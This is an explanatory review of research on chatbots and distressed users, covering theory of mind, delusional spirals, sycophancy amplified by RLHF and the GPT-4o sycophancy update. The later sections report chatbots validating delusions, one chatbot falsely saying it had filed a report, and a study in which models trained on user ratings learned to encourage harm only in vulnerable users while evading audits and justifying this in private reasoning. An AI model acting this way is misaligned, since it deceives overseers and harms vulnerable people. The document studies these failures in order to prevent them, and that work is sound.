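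A separate program then scored how similar in meaning the answers to the same question were, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.77 for Llama, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Qwen. Adding a profile changed the answers by about 21 per cent on this measure, with little difference between profiles. The average change ranged from 19 per cent for the ambitious profile to 22 per cent for the most self-directed one. Harry and colleagues conclude that the presence of a profile affects the models' answers, but its contents have little effect.

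The models in the experiment were answering as the person in the profile, so the results do not support a conclusion about how chatbots respond to their users. The instructions began "You are a person with the following characteristics" and told the model to answer as that person. When Llama was given the anxious profile, its answer to a question about military strength expressed worry about overthinking. This was a reasonable imitation of an anxious person, but it would be a poor way to help one. The profiles also described personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk, which are closer to traits than to how someone feels at a given moment.

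The similarity measure is another reason for doubt, because two answers to the same question share a topic and can score as similar even if one is gentle and the other brusque. Tone is what Harry and colleagues want a good professor to change. A better experiment would have the chatbot answer the same request from a panicked user and a confident one, then ask clinicians to guess which reply went to which user. The three models are also old, so even a sound result would be weak evidence about current ones.

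### Do reward models treat users alike?

In a second experiment, Harry and colleagues tested reward models, which score replies so that developers can train a chatbot to produce higher-scoring ones. GPT-4o wrote one reply to each of the 127 questions without any profile. Three reward models then scored each reply, first on its own and then with each profile attached as a description of the user. This time the instructions matched the question the researchers wanted to answer.

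The table shows how much each profile raised or lowered the scores, measured in Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). Values above 0.8 or below −0.8 usually count as large.

| Profile of the user | ArmoRM | DeBERTa | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed, vulnerable | +0.76 | −1.08 | −1.12 |
| Driven, assertive | +0.31 | −1.11 | −1.02 |
| Self-actualised | +0.77 | −0.91 | −1.09 |
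| Nonconformist, sceptical | +0.71 | −0.89 | −1.07 |
| Supportive, conventional | +0.58 | −0.90 | −1.02 |
| Risk-seeking, detached | +0.61 | −1.16 | −1.12 |

Harry and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which one reward model favours the distressed user and the other two penalise them. But DeBERTa and Skywork lower the score by about the same amount for every profile. They seem to react mainly to a long psychological description, whatever it contains. Only ArmoRM's scores vary much between profiles, and it scores the self-actualised user as highly as the distressed one.

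These scores do not show that a chatbot trained with Skywork would learn to give distressed users lower priority, although Harry and colleagues also warn that it would. Training generally rewards a reply for scoring better than other replies to the same message, so if a reward model takes the same amount off every reply to a distressed user, their ranking stays the same. The bias would matter if it changed the ranking, for instance by putting a brisk list of tips above a reassuring answer, but an experiment with one reply per question cannot reveal this.

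The two standards that Harry and colleagues set also conflict. They want replies to adapt to the user, but they want a reward model to give the same reply the same score for every user. If a panicked student needs reassurance first, a reply without it is worse for that student than for a confident one, and a good reward model should score it lower.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Researchers have disputed for years whether language models have it. Harry and colleagues recount that Michal Kosinski suggested it might have emerged spontaneously in large models, while Tomer Ullman found that trivial changes to the test stories made models fail.

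Newer tests measure two abilities separately, because a single score can hide a gap between them. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines explicit theory of mind as knowing that someone holds a certain mental state, and applied theory of mind as using that knowledge to predict what they will do or to judge what they have done. The gap also appears in some people with particular clinical conditions, who can identify what another person believes but fail to use it when they predict that person's behaviour.

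*SimpleToM* (2024), an earlier test, was designed to expose this gap. Its short stories never state whether a character notices something, so that a model cannot find the answer by matching words. The model has to use common sense, such as the fact that nobody can see into a closed Pringles can. It then answers questions about what the character knows, what they will do next, and whether their behaviour was reasonable.

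The gap matters for emotional support because good advice depends on applying theory of mind. Suppose a user writes that she told her sister everything was fine, and now feels hurt because the sister has not called. A chatbot may correctly state that the sister believes nothing is wrong. If it then advises the user to wait for a call, it has failed to use that inference, since the sister has little reason to call. A chatbot that recognises distress but makes no referral shows a similar gap.

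Even a perfect score on these tests would leave much of Brown's claim open. A test story contains all the facts the model needs, and its author knows the right answer. A user in distress may leave out the most important fact and may be unsure of their own feelings.

### Long conversations and delusional beliefs

A longer conversation gives a model more evidence about the user, which should improve its picture of them. It also fills the model's input with its own earlier replies. If twenty of those replies treated a false belief as plausible, the next is likely to do the same, since the model generates text that fits what came before. Which effect is stronger may differ between models.

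Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested five models with an invented user who comes to believe that observable reality is a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, they tested each chatbot on the user's first message, after 50 turns, and after all 116 turns. They looked for specific failures, such as confirming that the user's reflection was a malevolent entity. In their tests, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were the riskiest, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored better. A one-message test cannot show how a model behaves once a delusion has become the main subject of a long conversation.

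*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) credits this study with showing that accumulated context brings out differences between models, but objects that it covered only five models and used a loosely controlled script that adapted to the replies. The study's invented user also had no delusions about the chatbot. The paper's own tests, which identify four trajectories of model behaviour, make the chatbot part of the user's delusions. This makes the task harder, because the system has to recognise that the user may see it as conscious or as a source of secret knowledge, and that its reassurances will carry more weight than they should.

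One possible remedy is to give the model an explicit, up-to-date estimate of the user's condition. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers kept a running score of how closely a user's language resembled delusional language and made the chatbot's replies depend on it. This substantially reduced the growth of such language over the conversation. This suggests that a user model can help when the chatbot is forced to use it. Still, the score measures only words, which users can learn to avoid.

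### Could a system show its user model and accept corrections?

Pavlick wants systems for people in distress to be transparent about why they make their recommendations. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems that make each other worse. Users cannot see how the chatbot interprets what they write, and distress makes it harder for them to question its answers. People in acute distress tend to read neutral information as negative or as being about them, to jump to conclusions, and to accept new information as fact, particularly from an apparent authority. In earlier interview studies, some users felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot suddenly refused to discuss a topic without giving a reason they could understand.

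Giving users more information is only a partial remedy. Pendse and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of papers on explaining AI tested whether people could understand the explanations. They warn that explanations may make users less careful, because answers with reasons look more trustworthy. The reasons may also be incomplete. Holmov and colleagues note that the models Zhong and colleagues tested rarely mentioned the user's identity, even though it changed the models' behaviour. Similarly, a chatbot could recommend a breathing exercise because it has classified the user as anxious, but mention only the exercise's general benefits.

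Pendse and colleagues propose what they call reflective interpretability. Users should be able to make sense of where an answer came from, know the limits of the support, and have help in working out what the answer means for their own lives. The researchers adapt four practices from mental health care:

- Therapists begin by explaining their role. When a conversation turns to mental health, a chatbot could likewise explain how it produces replies and what it cannot help with, then ask what kind of support the user wants.
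- In an advance directive, a person writes down while well how a crisis looks for them and what help they would accept. A chatbot could ask for the same information, including the names of people the user trusts.
- Psychiatrists adjust a drug's dose according to the patient's response. A chatbot could show how the conversation would go under different kinds of therapy and let the user choose.
- Patients can appeal against decisions about their care. Users could report a harmful conversation to a team that investigates it and tells them what went wrong.

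Advance directives would improve the user model most, because they supply information that is hard to infer. One reason for an appeals process is the experience of a man who felt that ChatGPT had led him into delusions of saving the world. When he tried to report this to OpenAI, the chatbot misleadingly indicated that it had filed a report for him, and the company's support team sent boilerplate replies.

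Pendse and colleagues have not tested these proposals on users, and they acknowledge that the extra steps could put people off. Someone who turns to a chatbot at night because it is easy may feel watched if it first asks for the names of their friends. They therefore recommend that developers keep the features light and optional, and measure whether users feel more in control and are still willing to use the service.

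Corrections are technically possible. In *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*, Mysore, Jasim and colleagues built a system that recommends texts from a profile the user can edit. The 128 numbers of Holmov and colleagues can also be used to edit a language model's internal picture of the user. In one of their examples, lowering the estimate of the user's income led to cheaper travel suggestions. But an edit that also shifts other attributes could have effects the user didn't ask for. Editing can also weaken safeguards. Holmov and colleagues found that a model refused fewer harmful requests after they changed its estimate of the user's intentions.

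How much weight a system should give a user's correction depends on what the correction is about. If the system wrongly assumes that a user is married, or that they want advice when they want to be heard, the user knows better and the system should accept the correction at once. A user who denies being in danger may be hiding it, so the denial should lower the system's estimate of the danger but not rule it out. If a user insists that a suspicion about other people is true, the system can record the belief without treating it as fact.

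Displaying percentages seems a bad way to invite such corrections from someone who tends to read neutral information as a judgement. "Probably paranoid: 60 per cent" could do harm whether or not it is accurate. A chatbot can instead express the same uncertainty by asking an ordinary question, such as whether the user is mostly tired or something else is troubling them. The question shows the user what the system has inferred, and their answer can correct it.

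## How does a reply change the state of the person who reads it?

A system with a perfect user model would still have to choose what to write, and for that it needs to predict what each possible reply would do to the person. One way to write the problem is:

next state = f(present state, reply) + everything else

The function f determines the person's next state from their present state, the reply, and "everything else", which covers whatever happens in the meantime, such as a phone call from a sister. The causal effect of choosing one reply over another is the difference between the next states the two replies would produce. That difference varies from person to person because f also depends on traits and history.

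Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, describe how a reply may affect the person who reads it. The person interprets the reply through their existing beliefs and mood, gives it more weight if it sounds fluent and authoritative, and uses it in a judgement or decision. The outcome then affects how much they trust the next reply. This outline is conceptual and has no data. Evidence for particular mechanisms is uneven, and much of it comes from conversations between people.

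### Reassurance

Someone with health anxiety who asks whether a headache could be a tumour feels better when told it is almost certainly nothing. According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, reassurance makes the feared event seem less likely and passes some of the responsibility to whoever gives it. The relief from anxiety is temporary, but it rewards the asking and makes it more likely next time, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. The person also never finds out that nothing terrible happens when the question goes unanswered. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* adds that many people soon doubt whether the reassurance was genuine, so they ask for more and strain the relationship.

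Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004), in *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, followed 95 people in Leeds whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission. They recorded consultations and measured anxiety before the first one, straight afterwards, a week later and before the next appointment. Doctors gave reassurance in 97 per cent of consultations. Anxiety fell after the first consultation but was back at its starting level before the second. The immediate fall did not depend on how much reassurance the doctor had given, so some of the relief may have come from getting the appointment over with. Among the most anxious patients, those whose doctors volunteered more remarks such as "you look well" tended to be more anxious by the next appointment than those who heard fewer.

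The researchers did not randomize what the doctors said, and they tested many relationships, some of which could have appeared by chance. The study is therefore better evidence that reassurance wears off than that it makes anxiety worse.

For chatbots, the idea is still largely conjecture. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* argues that a chatbot's speed, patience and agreeableness let it take the place of a reassuring relative. It recommends that therapists ask about AI use and help patients practise tolerating distress, but acknowledges that nobody has tested its proposed strategies. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes one patient whose reliance included seeking reassurance, but a single case cannot show what the chatbot caused. Chatbots could plausibly have a stronger effect than people, because a friend eventually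 tires of a repeated question, while a chatbot will keep answering it at any hour.

An example with invented numbers shows how a reply's effect on later distress could mislead a developer. Two users rate their distress from 0 to 10 each evening, and both start at 6. Reassurance lowers the first user's distress by 3 points each evening but raises the next evening's starting level by 0.2. Coaching in how to handle the worry lowers the second user's distress by only 1 point each evening but also lowers the next evening's starting level by 0.2.

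| Evening | Reassurance: before | Reassurance: after | Coaching: before | Coaching: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 14 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

A developer who tested only one reply would choose reassurance, because the reassured user is 2 points better off after the first evening. The two users are level after the sixth conversation, and by the fourteenth the coached user is 3.2 points better off. The timing of the measurement matters as much as the length of the test. A developer who asked about distress before each conversation would see the coached user ahead by 0.4 points on the second evening, although that gap would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

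The result depends on the small daily carry-over, which a short test cannot measure. If it were 0.02 instead of 0.2 in each direction, the users would not be level until the fifty-first evening. Users may also give up on coaching in the first week, when it feels like the worse product. And someone who starts an evening with distress at 9 may be unable to learn anything until they get some relief.

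### Being heard, reframing and practice

The coached user improves because some effect of the conversation lasts into the next day. Practising a skill can achieve this most directly, since the person uses the skill when the chatbot is closed, for instance by waiting twenty minutes before checking a symptom again. Reframing can change how the person interprets events. Economides and colleagues give the example of a user who assumes malice in a conflict with someone else. A reply that acknowledges the user's feelings, keeps several explanations open and leaves the decision to the user is better than one that accepts the assumption and recommends a confrontation.

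Reframing and practice are central to cognitive behavioural therapy, which clinicians have tested in many trials. Those trials mostly compared whole courses of treatment, so they cannot show the effect of a single reframing, let alone one that a chatbot offers to a stranger.

Some clinical evidence suggests that being heard helps people in distress. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which patients did better when they and their therapists repaired breakdowns in their working relationship, and research on crisis lines in which people often improved during the call. Neither finding isolates the effect of listening, since patients who are already recovering may find it easier to repair the relationship, and acute distress often subsides by itself. Even when listening doesn't soothe, a person who feels understood may tell a chatbot more, which improves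 its model of the user.

Summarising what a person has said can also do harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations of people who had spiralled into delusions, and found that 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages contained a reflective summary of what the user had written. Counsellors use such summaries to show that they have listened, but the researchers counted them as a form of sycophancy. In a common pattern, the chatbot rephrased an idea, then went beyond summary by extending it and telling the user that it was unique and had grand implications. The study found that 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user.

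### Time taken from sleep and other people

A conversation can hurt someone even if every reply in it is good. Morrin lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from human contact among the harms that can develop without any overtly unsafe text. Here the harm depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Someone who spends an hour with a chatbot at two in the morning loses an hour of sleep if they would have slept, but very little if they would have lain awake worrying. Similarly, a chatbot can only replace time with a friend if the person had a friend to call.

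*AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* explains why socially anxious people might prefer a chatbot to human company. A chatbot is available on demand, does not directly judge them and lets them set the pace. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) worry that this preference could hinder recovery, because people who avoid the risk of rejection also miss the chance to learn how others really respond. As with reassurance, they would feel relief in the short term, but their fear would remain untested.

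In studies from OpenAI and MIT, heavy chatbot use went along with loneliness and emotional dependence, mostly among a subset of very isolated participants, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more. A University of British Columbia experiment found no sign that daily chatbot conversations made students lonelier. These findings do not establish that chatbots displace human contact, though it is reasonable to look for this, particularly in people who use a chatbot late at night.

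### Agreement and the feedback loop

Agreeing with how someone feels is different from agreeing with what they believe. "That sounds frightening" can be true whether or not the user's neighbours are spying on them. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) separates three forms of sycophancy: accepting the user's premises, hedging instead of giving clear guidance, and affirming the user's emotions. After longer runs of emotional affirmation, chatbots scored lower on safety intervention when the conversation became dangerous, with a correlation of about −0.33. This held for distressed users with and without delusions. Longer runs of hedging were associated with higher scores. Even warmth that endorses no false belief may therefore do harm if it replaces every other kind of reply. These findings are correlational, and a direct experiment would have to vary one form of sycophancy at a time.

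Dohnány and colleagues explain how a chatbot's agreement could help turn a suspicion into a delusion. A user tells the chatbot about the suspicion. Training on human approval has made the chatbot agreeable, so it validates the suspicion in a confident, sympathetic voice. The user takes this as independent confirmation and returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot then uses as context for its next reply. As the user grows more attached to the chatbot, its replies become more persuasive, while isolation leaves fewer people to disagree. The researchers compare the result to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

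If this account is right, some people will be more vulnerable than others. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so one validating reply can influence them more. People with insecure attachment or social anxiety may come to depend on an AI companion that never rejects them. Psychiatric illness also often brings loneliness, which leads to longer conversations.

To illustrate the loop, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user whose coworkers had gone to lunch without them, and another play the chatbot. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were, and the chatbot had one of six styles, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, more paranoid chatbot messages predicted more paranoid user replies (a coefficient of 0.374), and more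 paranoid user messages predicted more paranoid chatbot replies slightly more strongly (0.450).

This shows that two language models can drive each other in that direction. It is only weak evidence about people, because the simulated user, like the chatbot, tends to continue in the style of the preceding text. The researchers acknowledge this limit and call many aspects of their proposal speculative. Two of them have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at UK clinics. Those observations are a reason to investigate, but they cannot establish the cause.

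### A rational user who spirals

People who are neither careless nor ill may also fall into such a loop. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a mathematical model. The user in the model wants to know whether a vaccine is safe, which it is, and at first gives this a 50 per cent chance. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps.

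1. The user states an opinion at random, in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that the vaccine is safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time and voices doubts otherwise.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as news reports. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to safety. If the vaccine were dangerous, the chance would be 40 per cent.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π it is sycophantic, and chooses the claim that will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
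4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Since 0.6 ÷ 0.4 is 1.5, the update rule is simple:

new odds of danger = old odds × 1.5 after a claim that points to danger, or ÷ 1.5 after a claim that points to safety

Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood at any point. With these numbers, that happens once claims of danger outnumber claims of safety by twelve. The chance that the next claim points to danger is:

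π × (user's belief in danger) + (1 − π) × 0.4

With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), the chance that a reply supports the false belief in a danger is 40 per cent in every round, so the truth almost always wins. With π = 0.8, the chance is 48 per cent while the user is undecided and rises to 80 per cent once she is 90 per cent sure of the danger. The chatbot is not trying to convince her of anything, but a few unlucky rounds are enough to move her towards the falsehood, and her own messages then bring in more support for it.

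The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and occurred in half of the conversations at π = 1, when the user receives no real information. A chatbot that invented claims at random also misled some users, but less often, because its errors were unrelated to their opinions.

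Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything reduced the problem but didn't solve it. A sycophantic chatbot limited to facts can still choose which ones to report, such as one child's allergic reaction instead of a large study that found no harm. At π = 0.8 and with a user who is 90 per cent sure of the danger, the model's assumptions imply that about 55 per cent of this chatbot's claims point to danger, compared with 80 per cent for a chatbot that may invent them.

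Next, the researchers gave the user full knowledge of how the chatbot chooses its replies, except for the value of π. She starts with every value of π equally likely and estimates it together with the safety of the vaccine:

P(danger, π | claim) ∝ P(claim | danger, π) × P(danger, π)

An informed user knows that the chatbot may be flattering her, and she estimates π, the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. If the chatbot's claims keep matching whatever she has just said, she infers that π is high and discounts them. This made catastrophic spirals much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values, the flattery became obvious and the rate fell. A moderate flatterer is more dangerous to an informed user because many of its claims are honest, so she has good reason to keep learning from it and cannot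 tell which claims to ignore. A flattering chatbot that stated only facts misled informed users more often than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues point to two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose chat transcripts show that they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and kept spiraling anyway.

The first result is less surprising than the title suggests, because that user reasons rationally but from a false assumption about the chatbot. The result for the informed user is stronger. But both users get information only from the chatbot, while a real person might ask a doctor or notice that vaccinated friends are well. A belief about vaccines is also very different from a psychotic delusion, which may resist evidence from any source. The researchers chose numbers they considered plausible and report that other settings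 change the rates but not the general pattern. The model therefore shows that a spiral is possible without irrationality, but it can't be used to predict how often one occurs.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends this line of work by including the user's liking for flattery and the quality of outside sources. In its equations, belief can have two stable points, one of them delusional. A small correction might then have no lasting effect on someone at the delusional point, while a larger correction could move them out of it.

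An experiment with people supports part of the mechanism. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 adults tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was three even numbers, but most people first think of something narrower, such as "increases by two". A chatbot that confirms this guess might offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules and so doesn't show which is right. When the examples were random even numbers, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. With ordinary GPT-5.1 only 5.9 per cent did, about as few as with a version told to confirm their guesses (8.4 per cent), and both versions raised people's confidence. Agreement can therefore mislead people even without flattery or falsehood. The study took about five minutes and nobody had an emotional stake in the answer, so the result concerns how people learn from selected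 examples, not how delusions form.

### Traces of a loop in real conversations

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each such message raised the odds of further ones, and how quickly this influence faded:

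influence after k turns = β × e^(−λk)

β is the initial strength and λ the rate of decay. The influence of users on chatbots was strong (β = 5.68) but fell by half in under half a turn. Chatbots had a weaker initial influence on users (1.25) that lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's earlier messages also affected its later ones, with a half-life of about two and a half turns. Added up over a conversation, this was the largest influence of all, and on average it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. A chatbot that stops flattering the user could thus still keep a delusion going by staying consistent with what it wrote before.

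A rival explanation is that chatbots echo delusions that would have developed anyway, much as radio and television have supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Mehta and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and it fitted the data significantly worse. This is weaker evidence against the rival explanation than it may seem, because with so many messages even a small improvement in fit is statistically significant, and a third factor, such as a developing manic episode, could drive both sides of the conversation. Human raters also judged that a third of the user messages the program marked as delusional were not. The researchers say that their method cannot prove causation, and that deliberately prolonging delusions in an experiment would be unethical.

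Even if agreeing with a delusion strengthens it, flatly contradicting it may not help. Mehta and colleagues note that contradiction is often ineffective in therapy, and their data do not cover what happens after a chatbot refuses or corrects a user.

### Does risk build up over a trajectory?

These mechanisms all work over many exchanges, so Morrin argues in *JMIR Mental Health* that safety tests should follow whole conversations. Most tests grade one reply or the end of a short script, whereas harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot crossed boundaries late in a long session with a journalist in 2023, the company temporarily limited session length. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Morrin wants researchers to report when warning signs first appear, whether the user's certainty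 grows, and whether the chatbot's attempts to intervene persist.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim by replaying 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and having other chatbots write the next reply. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. With each additional 100 messages, replies that fed delusions became about 4 percentage points more common, even after the researchers allowed for similar replies earlier in the conversation. Longer histories had no clear effect on sycophancy or on replies that facilitated harm. Because the user's messages were fixed in advance, the experiment cannot show whether the chatbot's replies change the user.

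Replies do not always get worse as a conversation goes on. Morrin describes a 40-turn test by OpenAI in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as the conversation grew, while the October version was more stable. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, only Gemini moved steadily towards recognising the user's psychosis, while the other models went back and forth.

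These findings may not show that long conversations are what endangers people. The best-known cases came to light because they ended badly, and in hindsight almost any conversation can seem to lead up to a disaster. To estimate the risk, researchers would also need to study long, intense conversations that ended well. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) warns against treating "AI psychosis" as a new diagnosis, and argues that the changes people undergo with chatbots need not amount to psychosis or involve delusional beliefs. If so, a test that counts delusional statements could miss some of these changes and misclassify others.

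Morrin concedes that tests of single replies remain essential for acute dangers. He also concedes that even a complete transcript is not enough, because some of the highest-risk patients say the least. He therefore proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how strongly they want to continue. He also proposes finding out how they slept that night.

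## What goes wrong when a system is trained on users' approval?

A developer who could predict how each reply affects people would still have to train a chatbot to choose helpful replies. Much of that training relies on whether people like a reply, because a rating takes a second, while a change in someone's health can take weeks to appear.

### How ratings become a reward

Researchers call the standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps.

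1. The chatbot writes two or more replies to the same message, and a rater chooses the best.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score r. The gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer reply A to reply B: P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).
3. Developers adjust the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring replies more often, without letting it drift too far from the original model.

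Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this process can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit. If the third step works perfectly, the result is:

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(β × r)

The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a user writes that all their friends have turned against them. Before training, the chatbot agrees in 30 per cent of its replies and gently questions the claim in the rest. Sixty per cent of raters prefer the agreeing reply, so the reward model scores it ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, higher. (These numbers are invented.) With β = 1, the odds of agreement are multiplied by 1.5, and the chatbot agrees 39 per cent of the time. With β = 5, they are multiplied by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and it agrees 76 per cent of the time. The starting point also matters.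 With β = 5, a chatbot that originally agreed in 1 per cent of its replies would reach only 7 per cent.

Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that people favour agreement most when rating replies to their own messages. This would matter for a user in distress, who may both hold a false belief and rate the reply that agrees with it.

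Approval and accuracy can conflict. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. Shapira and colleagues later tested public reward models on factual questions that the user was wrong about. For each question, the models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

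Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between replies. In two of them, raters chose the more agreeable reply 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In the third, which drew raters from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement concerned correct claims, so raters were not simply rewarding flattery.

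When moral and interpersonal claims were wrong, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and −2.3 points in the five-country collection. People in distress often write about quarrels with friends and family, so ordinary users' ratings could be a poor guide on the subjects where people in distress need good advice. But the collections also differed in their questions and instructions, so it is hard to say why their gaps differed.

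Replacing human raters with a language model does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. After training with such rubrics, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of replies, compared with 36.9 per cent when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. A developer who wants a kind chatbot should therefore check how the rubric defines kindness.

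### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

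OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes, including those to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

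Users' approval then misled the company a second time. In a trial before the launch, a small group of users seemed to like the new version, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

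A written rule did not prevent this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. The company has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's personality even when user trials look good. It also acknowledged that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

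The account is OpenAI's own, and the company called it an early assessment. Because the company changed several things at once, the episode cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up button.

### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

Half a year before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains directly on such ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, as the chatbot, and language models played the users. In each round, the chatbot replied, the simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the results.

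In the therapy scenario, users wrote that they were tempted by something harmful, such as theft or substance abuse. At first, every user rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to provide it within a few rounds. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users reward encouragement. The background information implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and continued to give suitable advice to everyone else.

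Treating the two groups differently is the best strategy for a system trained only for approval, because each group rewards a different reply. This difference in treatment also makes the harm hard to find. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot scored about the same as before the training.

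The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a scenario about booking tickets, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking once the filter stopped it from lying about failed bookings. When the researchers let the therapy chatbot reason in private before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

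The users were simulated, which is a serious limitation because a few sentences of background made the vulnerable ones much easier to recognise than they would be in real life. The models still targeted them when the background did not call them gullible. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, although these models are now old.

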